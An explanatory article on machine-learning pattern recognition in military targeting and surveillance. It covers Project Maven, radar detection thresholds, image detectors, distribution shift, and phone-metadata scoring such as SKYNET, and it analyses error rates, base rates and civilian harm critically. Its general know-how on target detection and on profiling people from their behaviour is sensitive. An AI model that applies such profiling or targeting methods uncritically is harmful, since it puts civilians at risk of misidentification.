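# Pattern recognition and adaptive response in military AI targeting and surveillance

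## What targeting and surveillance systems do

Military pattern recognition is the use of software to pick out things of military interest in sensor data and records, such as a vehicle in a drone video, a radar that has begun to transmit, or a person whose daily movements resemble a courier's. Adaptive response is how armed forces and their machines act on what is found and adjust when the first results come in. Radar operators did both by eye in the 1940s. In the 2010s, machine learning, in which software derives its rules from labelled examples instead of having programmers write them, became good enough to take over much of the initial review of the data. The United States now uses such software for targeting decisions, and Russia, China and Israel are adopting comparable systems for uses ranging from logistics to cyber operations, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is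 the Target*.

Surveillance and targeting systems share much of their data but produce different results. Surveillance shows who or what is in a place and what has changed there, while targeting produces a decision to act against one particular thing. Surveillance does not always lead to action. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some US drones filmed around the clock and nobody ever watched the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS. In other cases, surveillance can lead to action very quickly. Homeland Security News Wire reports that US forces came close to boarding a Chinese merchant ship because an AI system with access to intercepted signals and public data had led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components for Iran.

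### One target from start to finish

US forces divide the targeting cycle, which runs from finding a possible target to attacking it and assessing the result, into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A possible target might be a truck-mounted missile launcher parked under trees beside a road.

To find a target, the military can use automatic target recognition, which is software that finds and labels military objects in imagery or radar data. When a drone passes over, the software might draw a box round a long shape under branches and label it a launcher, with a score of 0.83. To fix the target, staff need a precise position and a firmer identification, so the software combines the detection with other evidence about the same spot, such as a radio intercept from that morning or a satellite picture from last week showing the road empty. If the truck then drives off, tracking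 software follows it by linking the box in each video frame to the box in the next. Tracking is most likely to fail at junctions and under bridges, where the software can swap the labels of two similar trucks.

In the fourth step, also named "target", officers decide whether to attack, with what, and on whose authority. They estimate the harm to civilians and check lists of protected sites. Software can rank the aircraft and missiles within reach. An aircraft then engages, and guidance software steers the weapon. Afterwards the military estimates what it hit and with what effect, in a battle damage assessment, and uses this to draw up the list of next targets.

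The later steps may not catch an early mistake. If the shape under the trees was a timber lorry, the tracking, choice of missile and guidance will work as well on it as they would on a military target.

A decision-support system, such as the US Maven Smart System, analyses data and recommends actions that a person may accept or reject. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy is a long-standing example. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect air-defence radars, and it circles until its seeker picks up a matching radar signal, then dives onto the source without anyone approving that particular target. Autonomy depends on where the last human decision falls, so it is a poor measure of sophistication. The Harpy is decades old and simple by current standards, while a very advanced system can still leave the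 final decision to a person.

### Counting mistakes

Suppose software examines 100 vehicles on a road and flags some as launchers, and someone later establishes the ground truth, meaning what each vehicle really was.

| | Really a launcher | Something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Ten of the 100 vehicles are launchers, so the base rate, the share of real targets in the whole population, is 10%. The software flagged eight of the launchers and missed two. It also flagged nine harmless vehicles, which are false alarms. Recall is the share of real targets that the software flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real targets, here 8 of 17, or 47%.

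Those last three figures all describe the same results. An officer who hears that the software finds 80% of launchers and wrongly flags only 10% of everything else may well not realize that more than half of its flags are wrong. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The software sorted 89 of the 100 vehicles correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would have sorted 90 correctly.

Precision also changes with the base rate, even when the software is unchanged. If the same ten launchers were among 1,000 vehicles, the software would still flag eight of them, but it would also wrongly flag 10% of the other 990. Those 99 false alarms would lower precision to about 7%.

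The threshold is the score above which the software flags an item or a commander acts. Lowering it flags more launchers but also more lorries. If a lower setting flagged all ten launchers in the table and 27 of the other vehicles, recall would rise to 100%, the false-alarm rate would triple to 30%, and precision would fall to 27%. Unless the scores separate launchers from everything else perfectly, someone has to decide whether missed launchers or false alarms are worse.

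Calibration is how closely the software's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the software gave each of its 17 flagged vehicles a score of 90%, about 15 should be launchers. Only eight are, so the scores would be far too high, and a rule such as "attack only above 90%" would offer much less protection than it appears to.

### From drone footage to the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven, the best documented system now in use, in 2017. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes its first job as sorting through unwatched drone footage of Middle Eastern battlegrounds to pick out possible militant hideouts. Satellites also produced far more imagery than analysts could review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the firm's imagery.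 Google was an early partner in Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, soon took its place.

"Maven" now refers to both a programme and a platform. Project Maven is the wider programme, and its products include the computer-vision models that label objects. The Maven Smart System is the platform that puts those labels on a map alongside drone video, radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. Palantir is its main software supplier. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, counted 179 data sources in the version that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, was running in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. Combining the data may matter as much to the people doing the work as recognising objects. Drew Cukor, the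 retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said that his staff used to spend 97% of their time getting data together and 3% analysing it.

US forces used the technology in operations well before the war with Iran. They ran earlier versions during the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan and in support of Israel after October 2023, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Russian by Mail.ru's *WP*. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) investigated still earlier experiments in Somalia and found no evidence that AI had reduced harm there. In May 2024, a five-year contract opened the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

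The Pentagon's public demonstrations, which CSIS describes, show in some detail what the user sees. In the example of the launcher under the trees, a yellow box appears around the launcher in the live video, and the user can confirm or correct the label. When the user selects the box, the platform lists nearby weapons and aircraft, and an algorithm ranks them while the user compares time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen, and watches the result through the same sensor feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that this sequence used to require eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand.

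A demonstration does not show how much checking happens in the middle of that sequence in practice. GZERO Media (2026) relays Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who started as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, with little idea why the software had flagged them. One man's account cannot establish how often this happens, but the workflow clearly permits it.

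### What language models added, and which ones

In late 2024 the Pentagon began to integrate Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, into Maven. A large language model is software trained on vast quantities of text that can answer questions in ordinary language and summarise or draft documents. Claude let users ask about the thousands of detections that computer vision had already marked on the map. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that such models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action.

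Klare writes that commanders can request a list of targets of a given kind, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, and have the system rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. This updating is the most literal form of adaptation in Maven, and it means an error in a damage report can carry over into the next target list. According to the BBC's sources, cited in TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, the models helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors.

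The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026, after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and set a six-month deadline for removing its products, including Claude. The department missed that deadline. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", while several people familiar with the matter said that Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reprints the report).

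Six days later Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on American television that the replacement was complete and had not affected operations. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that he named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and said that users who build applications choose among them. His list covered the whole department and did not specify which model now does Claude's old work on Maven's targeting screens. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* notes that the department's general AI portal, GenAI.mil, also offers OpenAI, xAI and Google models, but that portal is separate from Maven, so its selection does not establish which models Maven uses.

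Belfiore (2026) points out in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* that Sankar is also a supplier talking about his own platform. "No operational impact" could mean that the system kept running, or that the new models make no more mistakes than the old one, which is a far stronger claim and would need a measurement. Different models fail in different ways, so error rates from the Claude period do not necessarily apply to the new models.

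### How large it has become

Maven's user base doubled during 2026, from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official whose remarks were reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In March, the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, a permanent line in the defence budget, by the end of the fiscal year. The Marine Corps extended access to all its commands from 1 October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

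Much of this growth has little to do with choosing targets, so a count of Maven users includes people who don't select them. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 applications in Maven during the first two weeks of the Iran war, including a tool that summarises diplomatic cables. That figure comes from one official, and The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* found no second source for it.

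The figures for targeting itself come from people with different access and different interests.

| Figure | Who gave it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war | Think-tank analysts, naming no official source | CSIS |
| Over 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours | Defense Department officials | Terrill |
| Over 13,000 targets in 38 days | White House; also Stanley | Klare; Harper |
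| Capacity of 1,000 targets a day before language models, 5,000 with them | Manson, a journalist | GZERO Media |
| Planning for 1,000 strikes in a day: once 50 people for two weeks, now one person for four hours | Sankar, for the vendor | Stan |

The strike counts are reasonably consistent with each other but far below the capacity figure of 5,000. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, and the first four days averaged about 500. The 5,000 is therefore the number of targets the system can "process", not the number struck, and "process" might mean anything from drawing a box on a screen to finishing a strike plan. The figure may also not be independent evidence. An unnamed official at the geospatial agency told Manson that language models multiply targeting speed by five, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, so the 5,000 may just be 1,000 multiplied by five.

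Sankar claims a larger gain than the unnamed official, whose two multipliers imply a fiftyfold improvement. Fifty people working eight-hour days for two five-day weeks put in 4,000 hours, so one person doing the job in four hours is a thousandfold gain. The two figures may refer to different tasks. Army exercises support the general claim that far fewer staff can now run a targeting cell, but nobody has published a check on the thousandfold figure.

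None of these numbers measures error. The White House claimed that all 13,000 targets were legitimate military ones, but Klare notes that The New York Times and other outlets reported the destruction of civilian facilities. A strike on the first day hit a primary school in Minab. The 13,000 corresponds to the 17 at the end of the top row in the table of 100 vehicles. To judge the system, an outsider would need to know how many targets were correctly and wrongly identified, the equivalents of the eight and the nine in that row. Officials have given only the total and an assurance that none were wrongly identified.

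## Detecting objects in imagery and radar

Finding a possible target is the first step of the targeting cycle, and the problem is much older than machine learning. A sensor returns a reading even when it points at an empty field, so detecting an object means judging that a reading stands out enough from the background. Detectors of every generation compute a number and compare it with a threshold. They differ in how they set the threshold and in how well people can predict the resulting errors.

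### Radar: a threshold that follows the noise

A radar sends out pulses and measures the power that comes back. It divides the area it covers into cells, each a small span of distance and direction, and records one power reading per cell. An aircraft or a truck usually returns a strong echo. But every reading also contains noise from the receiver's electronics, and many contain clutter, unwanted echoes from waves, rain or trees.

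A fixed threshold works badly when the background varies. A threshold set for a calm sea will fill the screen with false alarms in a storm, and one set for storms will miss small boats in calm weather. Constant false-alarm-rate detection avoids this problem by estimating the background separately for each cell. In the textbook version, the radar averages the power in N neighbouring cells, multiplies that average by a factor a, and flags the cell if its own power exceeds the result. It skips the cells directly alongside because a large target can spill over into them and inflate the estimate.

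The size of a depends on how many false alarms the operators will tolerate. If P is the chance that the radar flags a cell containing nothing but noise, then:

a = N(P^(-1/N) - 1)

The formula comes from the statistics of receiver noise, whose power follows an exponential distribution. The chance that a noise reading exceeds k times the true average is therefore e^(-k). If a radar had the true average, it could solve e^(-k) = P, which gives k = 9.2 for P = 0.0001. In practice it has only an estimate from N noisy readings, and that estimate will sometimes be too low. Averaged over every value the estimate might take, the chance of a false alarm is (1 + a/N)^(-N). Setting this equal to P and solving for a gives the formula.

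With N = 16 and P = 0.0001, P^(-1/N) is about 1.78, so a is 16 times 0.78, or about 12.5. This is higher than 9.2 because the noise has to be estimated. With four neighbours a would be 36, and with 64 it would fall to 9.9, but cells further away are less likely to share the same background.

Suppose the 16 neighbours average 2 units of power. The threshold is then about 25, and the radar flags a truck with a reading of 30. If the same truck drives into rougher country where the neighbours average 10, the threshold rises to about 125 and the radar misses it. Adjusting the threshold this way keeps the false-alarm rate constant but lowers recall.

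At a rate of one false alarm in 10,000 cells, a radar with a million cells will produce about 100 false alarms on every scan. The table compares stricter and looser settings for N = 16 and a target whose echo averages 20 times the noise. The echo fluctuates from scan to scan, as a vehicle's does when it turns.

| Chance of a false alarm per cell | Factor a | False alarms per million cells | Share of targets found in one scan |
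|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5.3 | 10,000 | 78% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12.5 | 100 | 56% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 21.9 | 1 | 36% |

If ten such targets were in view at the middle setting, the radar would find five or six of them along with the 100 false alarms, so its precision would be about 5%. Radar software therefore usually waits for a second detection close to the first. If it checks the nine cells around each of the 100 false alarms on the next scan, the chance that random noise produces any matching pair is less than one in ten. However, only 31% of the real targets will show up on both scans. Waiting also doesn't filter out a ridge or a wind farm, which returns an echo on every scan.

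The false-alarm rate stays constant only while the neighbouring cells resemble the one under test, which they don't at a shoreline. If a land cell has clutter ten times stronger than the water's and half of its 16 neighbours are over water, the average is too low, and the chance of a false alarm rises from the intended 0.01% to about 0.55%. Convoys cause the opposite error by making the threshold too high. If the noise averages 1 and one of the 16 neighbours contains a truck with a reading of 100, the threshold rises from about 12 to about 90, and the radar misses a second truck with a reading of 50.

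### How a neural network finds a vehicle in a picture

Radar engineers can calculate a false-alarm rate because receiver noise follows a known formula. No formula describes everything a drone might film besides a missile launcher, so image software has to learn from examples how to recognize launchers.

People first draw boxes around the objects in thousands of images and label each box. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network processes an image and outputs its own boxes and labels. A program measures how far these are from the human ones and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the difference. After enough repetitions, the early operations typically respond to edges and patches of texture, and later ones to combinations of these, such as a row of wheels.

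Maven began with a very small demonstration of object detection. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a colleague of Drew Cukor paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared. The demonstration helped win over the deputy defense secretary, Robert Work, who approved the project in April 2017.

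Given a new image, a trained detector proposes many candidate boxes, often thousands, and scores each one for every class in its list, perhaps 0.83 for "launcher", 0.11 for "lorry" and 0.02 for "bus". It then discards the boxes whose best score is below a threshold. Several boxes usually remain around each vehicle, so the detector finally removes duplicates by measuring how much the boxes overlap.

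Suppose two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 40 high, and one sits 20 pixels to the right of the other. They share 3,200 of the 4,800 pixels they cover together, an overlap of 67%. If the limit is 50%, the software keeps the box with the higher score and deletes the other. This is correct if both boxes mark the same lorry, but two lorries can overlap just as much when one is parked partly behind the other, and the software then deletes the box for a real vehicle. Raising the limit above 67% would keep both boxes but lead to more double counting elsewhere.

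Video adds another problem because a basic detector treats each frame as a separate picture. At 30 frames a second, a model that finds a man in 90% of frames will miss him in about three frames every second. Maven's first models did something like this when US forces tried them in Somalia. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix 2026), Katrina Manson says that the boxes marking objects flickered on and off, that the software was "picking up everything", and that the analysts soon stopped using it. The project then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the software. One question was whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

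The same deployment produced Maven's first well-known success. Kraus reports that during a live raid, an algorithm marked someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. Kraus also reports that more than half of Maven's detections at that stage were wrong. A find like the one in the raid can make up for many false detections if an analyst can dismiss each at a glance. That tradeoff changes if the analyst is short of time or people begin to act on detections without checking them.

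An engineer who sets a constant false-alarm-rate radar to 1 in 10,000 knows what rate to expect in plain noise before switching it on. Setting a neural network's threshold to 0.8 implies no particular false-alarm rate. Someone has to measure the rate on labelled images, and the result applies to images like those.

### Something is there, what it is, and whose it is

Detection establishes that something is there. Classification puts it in a category, such as person, truck or tank, or a particular type of tank. Identification establishes whose it is, or exactly which one. Software that detects and classifies objects well may be no help in identifying them, because the necessary evidence is often not in the picture. Russia and Ukraine both operate the Soviet-designed T-72, for example, so software can label a tank "T-72" correctly without establishing whose it is. Markings, position or intercepted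 radio traffic might show which army it belongs to.

The gap is much wider for civilian vehicles. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it labels something a pickup truck, and one pickup in 50 in the district belongs to an armed group. Less than 2% of the objects labeled "pickup" will then be pickups belonging to the group. The screen shows the same score whether the operator is looking for any pickup or only for the group's.

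Early army exercises did little to test identification. In one from the summer of 2020, described in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), a program scanned satellite images of a base in North Carolina, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm it. When they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes an exercise in late 2020 in which the object was an inflatable tank standing in the open. Detecting the inflatable counted as a success in the exercise. In a war, the same detection would be a false alarm, and an enemy might have put the inflatable there to cause one.

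Commanders may sometimes decide to manage without identification. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson reports an argument she heard about a possible war in the western Pacific. Once civilian ships have had time to leave a stretch of sea, US forces might use an algorithm that can detect a vessel even if it can't identify it. The vessel's presence in that area would substitute for identification. This is reasonable only if the civilians have left, and US forces would still have to keep their own ships out of the area.

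When a drone selects its own target, nobody checks how its software has classified the object before impact. In *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, Katola (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run neural networks, in the wreckage of such a drone. The object-recognition code was unencrypted and readable. Such code can show which classes of object the developers told the drone to look for, but investigators would need a flight log to see what label and score the final image received. Finding recognition software does not by itself prove that no operator pointed the drone at the target.

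### The Barisha strike

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a man named Barakat home. He later told the US broadcaster NPR that they had finished a day's work at an olive press and bought coffee on the road. Helicopters attacked the vehicle, killing both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

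Maven's part in this became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. As Shabibi retells it, US forces were pointing most of their surveillance at the compound, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation and never released the results.

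On this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and a test that scored only detection would count this as a success. If the label was "vehicle", the classification was also correct. The dispute is entirely about identification, meaning whether the men in the vehicle were fighters or farm workers, and nothing in the published account suggests that Maven offered an answer. Someone else had to decide, with very little time. A commander with troops on the ground might well see a vehicle moving near a raid on the most wanted man in the world as a threat, though it might equally be carrying three men home.

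Shabibi calls this an "AI-powered attack", which is somewhat stronger than the sequence he describes supports. A person ordered the strike, and the public doesn't know what the screen showed him, what other evidence he had, or why the military rejected the claim. But the detection still mattered, because nobody would have attacked the vehicle if nobody had noticed it. Better detection gives commanders more objects to make decisions about, and unless identification improves at the same rate, some people whom the older system would have missed will be misidentified and attacked. This would happen even if the detector made no mistakes.

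### Maven's 60% and the analysts' 84%

The most specific public figures on Maven's accuracy come from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that reporting, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the army's 18th Airborne Corps. The tests predate the current models by several years, so the figures are a poor guide to what Maven can do in 2026.

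The two figures were hard to interpret even when they were new. "Identified" could refer to recall or to precision. If it means recall, an engineer could easily have raised the figure by lowering the detection threshold, and neither figure comes with a false-alarm rate. The summary omits how long the analysts had per image, although speed was the main reason for buying the software. It also omits how closely a box had to fit the object and whether calling a tank a lorry counted as half right or wrong.

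The comparison also scores the software and the analysts separately, although the army uses them together. If both figures measure recall, analysts who examine only what the software has flagged can find at most 60% of the objects, fewer than the 84% they would find alone. Analysts who search the whole image and then check the software's boxes would find at least 84%. They would find about 94% if they and the software miss objects independently, since 40% of 16% is 6.4%. The man in the bushes in Somalia and the vehicle in Barisha suggest that the software found some things that people overlooked. But the 60% limit applies to any imagery that people don't have time to search.

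Maven has probably improved a good deal since the army's exercises of 2023 and 2024. CSIS wrote in 2026 that by all accounts the Maven Smart System's performance had improved dramatically since then, but it was judging the platform as a whole and gave no detection rate.

### Deserts, snow and sea spray

According to the summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and its success rate fell in other environments. This is distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. GZERO Media makes the general claim that algorithms trained in one environment fail in another.

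Training reinforces any feature that separates launchers from other things in the training images, even if that feature has nothing to do with launchers. In desert imagery, a dark vehicle with a sharp shadow stands out against pale, even ground, so the model learns to rely partly on the shadow and the contrast. Overcast skies remove the shadow, snow covers the vehicle's outline, and ploughed fields and hedges add other dark rectangles.

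A small drop in scores can greatly reduce recall. The eight launchers flagged in the earlier table of 100 vehicles might have scores of 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.87, 0.85, 0.83 and 0.81, with the threshold at 0.80. If snow takes 0.10 off each score, only three remain above the threshold and recall falls from 80% to 30%. The operator gets no warning and just sees fewer boxes, as they would if there were fewer launchers. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 would bring the eight back, but only someone with labelled pictures of launchers in snow could know that 0.70 was the right setting, or how many hay bales the detector would also flag.

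A constant false-alarm-rate radar adjusts to a change of background by itself, because it measures the neighbouring cells on every scan. A neural network relies on its training set, so it adjusts only after somebody collects new images and retrains it. US forces had to do this after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Manson told Bateman that the models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The targeting cell gathered more satellite imagery, pressed Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms, and had models retrained overnight on the long column of Russian armour heading for Kyiv.

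The effort seems to have worked, at least in volume. By May 2022, Kraus writes, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians, with 70 on some days and a record of 267 on one. Like the strike counts from Iran, these figures have no error rate. A column of tanks on a road is also about as favourable a target as there is for a detector, since almost everything in it is military.

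Weather can degrade a model within a single theatre. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) draws on interviews with soldiers who had noticed an algorithm getting worse as conditions changed. It still worked, but they knew it could do better and went to the developers, who improved it across different kinds of weather. The army and its contractors were working in 90-day cycles of development and testing, which made such repairs fairly quick. The soldiers noticed the problem because they knew the ground well enough to see that something was missing. A unit that had just arrived, or had stopped looking at the raw images, might not have noticed.

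Changing the sensor can affect detection as much as changing the terrain. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre resolution, a tank about seven metres long is seen from above and spans about 23 pixels. A low-flying drone may film the same tank from the side, with hundreds of pixels along the hull and half of it hidden behind a wall. Radar works through cloud, but it shows the tank mostly as bright points where metal surfaces face the antenna, and these points move when the tank turns by a few degrees. A model trained on only one of these views learns little that helps it recognise the tank in another.

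The Pentagon had trouble putting target recognition on small drones for a possible war with China. Developers took Maven algorithms that had looked for things like tanks in satellite imagery and trained them on a large new collection of pictures of Chinese vessels. Manson says the software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, and that officials showed this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the summer of 2025. On the small robotic boats, spray on the lens could make the algorithm lose the ship it was tracking. She concludes that automatic target recognition has not been successful on these drones, though accuracy was only part of the problem. The algorithms also arrived late and were hard to fit to many different drones, and the drone makers preferred their own.

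Ukraine has published more recent and more encouraging results. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reported in September 2026 that seven companies had flown drones against a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock onto the vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Companies needed two hits in up to three attempts to pass, and six of the seven passed.

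This is good evidence that short-range automatic guidance works on a target of this kind, but weaker evidence of how often it works. The result is consistent with drones that miss 30% of the time. Such a drone would pass this kind of test 78% of the time, and if all seven companies' drones were that good, the chance of six or more passing would be about 53%. The published scenario also mentions only one type of vehicle and no civilian traffic, so a drone that locked onto the first moving vehicle of any kind could have passed.

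## Inferring who someone is from behaviour and contacts

A fighter at home in ordinary clothes looks like his neighbours, so software cannot recognise him by shape as it can a missile launcher. Armed forces and intelligence agencies instead try to identify him from his pattern of life, a record of a person's or place's routine movements and contacts. Most of that record now comes from phones. A mobile network logs which numbers were in contact, when, for how long, and through which mast. This information, called metadata, does not include what people said, but it covers almost everyone who carries a phone, and software can search all of it at once.

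### How phone records become a score

Analysts start by turning the raw log into features, each a number that describes one habit, such as how many towns a phone visited in a month. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States, did this in its SKYNET programme. The Intercept's *SKYNET*, a leaked NSA overview of the programme, lists phones that only receive calls or are often switched off, frequent swapping of SIM cards or handsets, and people who travel together. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) takes similar examples from a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often could raise a person's score. These habits also have innocent explanations, especially in a war, when people lose phones and flee their homes.

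Software then compares the features of known members with those of other people and learns which combinations separate the two groups. The NSA used a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone visited more than six towns and whether most of its calls were incoming, learned from a different random portion of the data. If 83 of 100 trees classify a person as a member, that person scores 83. The program scores everyone in the population this way, ranks them, and flags everyone above a cut-off that people choose.

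A score of 83 can mean far less than an 83% chance of membership, because the chance also depends on how common members are in the population. Suppose the trees were trained on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and 83% of the people with that score in this even mix were members. In a population where one person in 100 is a member, the same score corresponds to a chance of just under 5%, since non-members are 99 times as common as members.

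### Why most flagged people can be innocent

The base rate matters even more for identifying people than it did for the vehicles in the earlier examples, because members of armed groups are usually rare. Suppose a system screens 1,000,000 people with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate.

| | 1% are members | 0.1% are members |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Members flagged | 9,000 | 900 |
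| Other people flagged | 9,900 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 48% | 8% |

To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the system would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% in the left column and 0.01% in the right.

A second check can clear many of the people wrongly flagged if it uses different evidence. If analysts reviewed all 18,900 people flagged in the left-hand column, kept every member and cleared nine in ten of the others, precision would rise to 90%. At an hour per person, though, that review would take one analyst more than nine working years, so the temptation to shorten it is strong. Analysts who look only at the same phone records will tend to make the same mistakes as the software.

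### Where the errors come from

Agencies have few known members to train the software on, and are often unsure that these people are members. The members they have caught or traced may also differ from those who have escaped notice. If the known couriers were all careless with their phones, the software will learn to find careless couriers. Agencies can get more examples by loosening the definition of a member, but the software then learns to find people who only loosely fit the original definition.

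According to Human Rights Watch (2024), a 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of data science described positive-unlabelled learning, in which software learns from some confirmed members and a large group of people whose status is unknown. The simplest version treats that whole group as non-members. Suppose 1,000 people share a habit, 100 of them are members, and the agency knows of 20. The software will estimate that 2% of people with that habit are members, when the true figure is 10%. If the agency knows a fifth of all members whatever their habits, every estimate is too low by the same factor, so the ranking is unaffected and an engineer can correct the scores. But if it knows half of the missile crews and one in 20 of the guards, the software will rank people who behave like missile crews too high relative to people who behave like guards.

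Human Rights Watch writes that the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". This is too harsh on the method in general, which works reasonably well when the known examples are typical, but it is a fair worry here because nobody outside the military can find out whether the known militants were typical.

The software also scores phones, which people sometimes share. If a militant gives his phone to his son, it is still linked to months of the father's calls and journeys. An Israeli officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that most of the mistakes he saw came from militants passing their phones to a son, an older brother or "just a random man".

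Some non-members behave like members. Hamas ran Gaza's ministries and police as well as an armed wing, so a civil defence worker might call the same offices as a fighter and turn up at the same bombed building. A fighter's brother might also look like a member because he calls the fighter. If two groups use their phones in similar ways, more phone data can't separate them, and telling them apart requires other kinds of evidence.

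Even a phone score that correctly identifies someone as a member of an organisation cannot show whether that person is a lawful target. The Israeli military's statement to The Guardian, which the IDF published, treats as lawful targets people identified as members of an organised armed group, such as the Hamas military wing, and people taking a direct part in hostilities. A payroll clerk in a Hamas-run ministry may belong to the organisation without fitting either category, and a teenager who is fighting today may be a lawful target even if his phone records show no history of membership. Human Rights Watch adds that the laws of war presume a person to be a civilian, while a suspicion score starts by comparing everyone with militants.

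### SKYNET and the seven couriers

The NSA's courier search is the only system of this kind whose developers' test results are public. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the NSA's slides, dated June 2012. The NSA wanted to find al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. It had seven known couriers' phones and about 80 features to work with.

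Analysts tested the method by removing one courier from the training data, training the software on the other six and 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani phones, and checking how high the removed courier scored. They repeated this for each of the seven couriers. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a target, which introduces little error because couriers are so rare. They recorded the false-alarm rate at the score cut-off that missed half of the couriers.

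| Method | False-alarm rate at 50% misses | The same rate applied to 55 million phones |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average courier | 20% | 11,000,000 |
| Random forest, seven couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest, with extra examples from intelligence reports | 0.008% | 4,400 |

The right-hand column is calculated by multiplication and doesn't appear in the slides. It shows that even a very low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms in a very large population. If Pakistan had 1,000 courier phones, a number chosen only for illustration, the best method would find 500 of them and wrongly flag 4,400 others, for a precision of about 10%. With 100 courier phones, precision would be about 1%.

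The test was also far too small to support such exact percentages. A rate of 0.008% in 100,000 phones is eight phones. Missing "half" of seven couriers means finding three or four, which is consistent with a true recall from about 10% to 90%. The extra training examples came from reports that contained the word "courier", but the phones in those reports didn't necessarily belong to couriers. Analysts then kept only the phone numbers with "interesting" travel patterns, so they partly chose the examples by the behaviour the software was supposed to discover.

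Another measure in the slides, mean reciprocal rank, however, got worse when the analysts added the extra examples, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of one divided by each courier's position in the ranking, so a courier in first place contributes 1 and one in tenth place contributes 0.1. There were so few couriers that one of them slipping a few places could have caused the drop.

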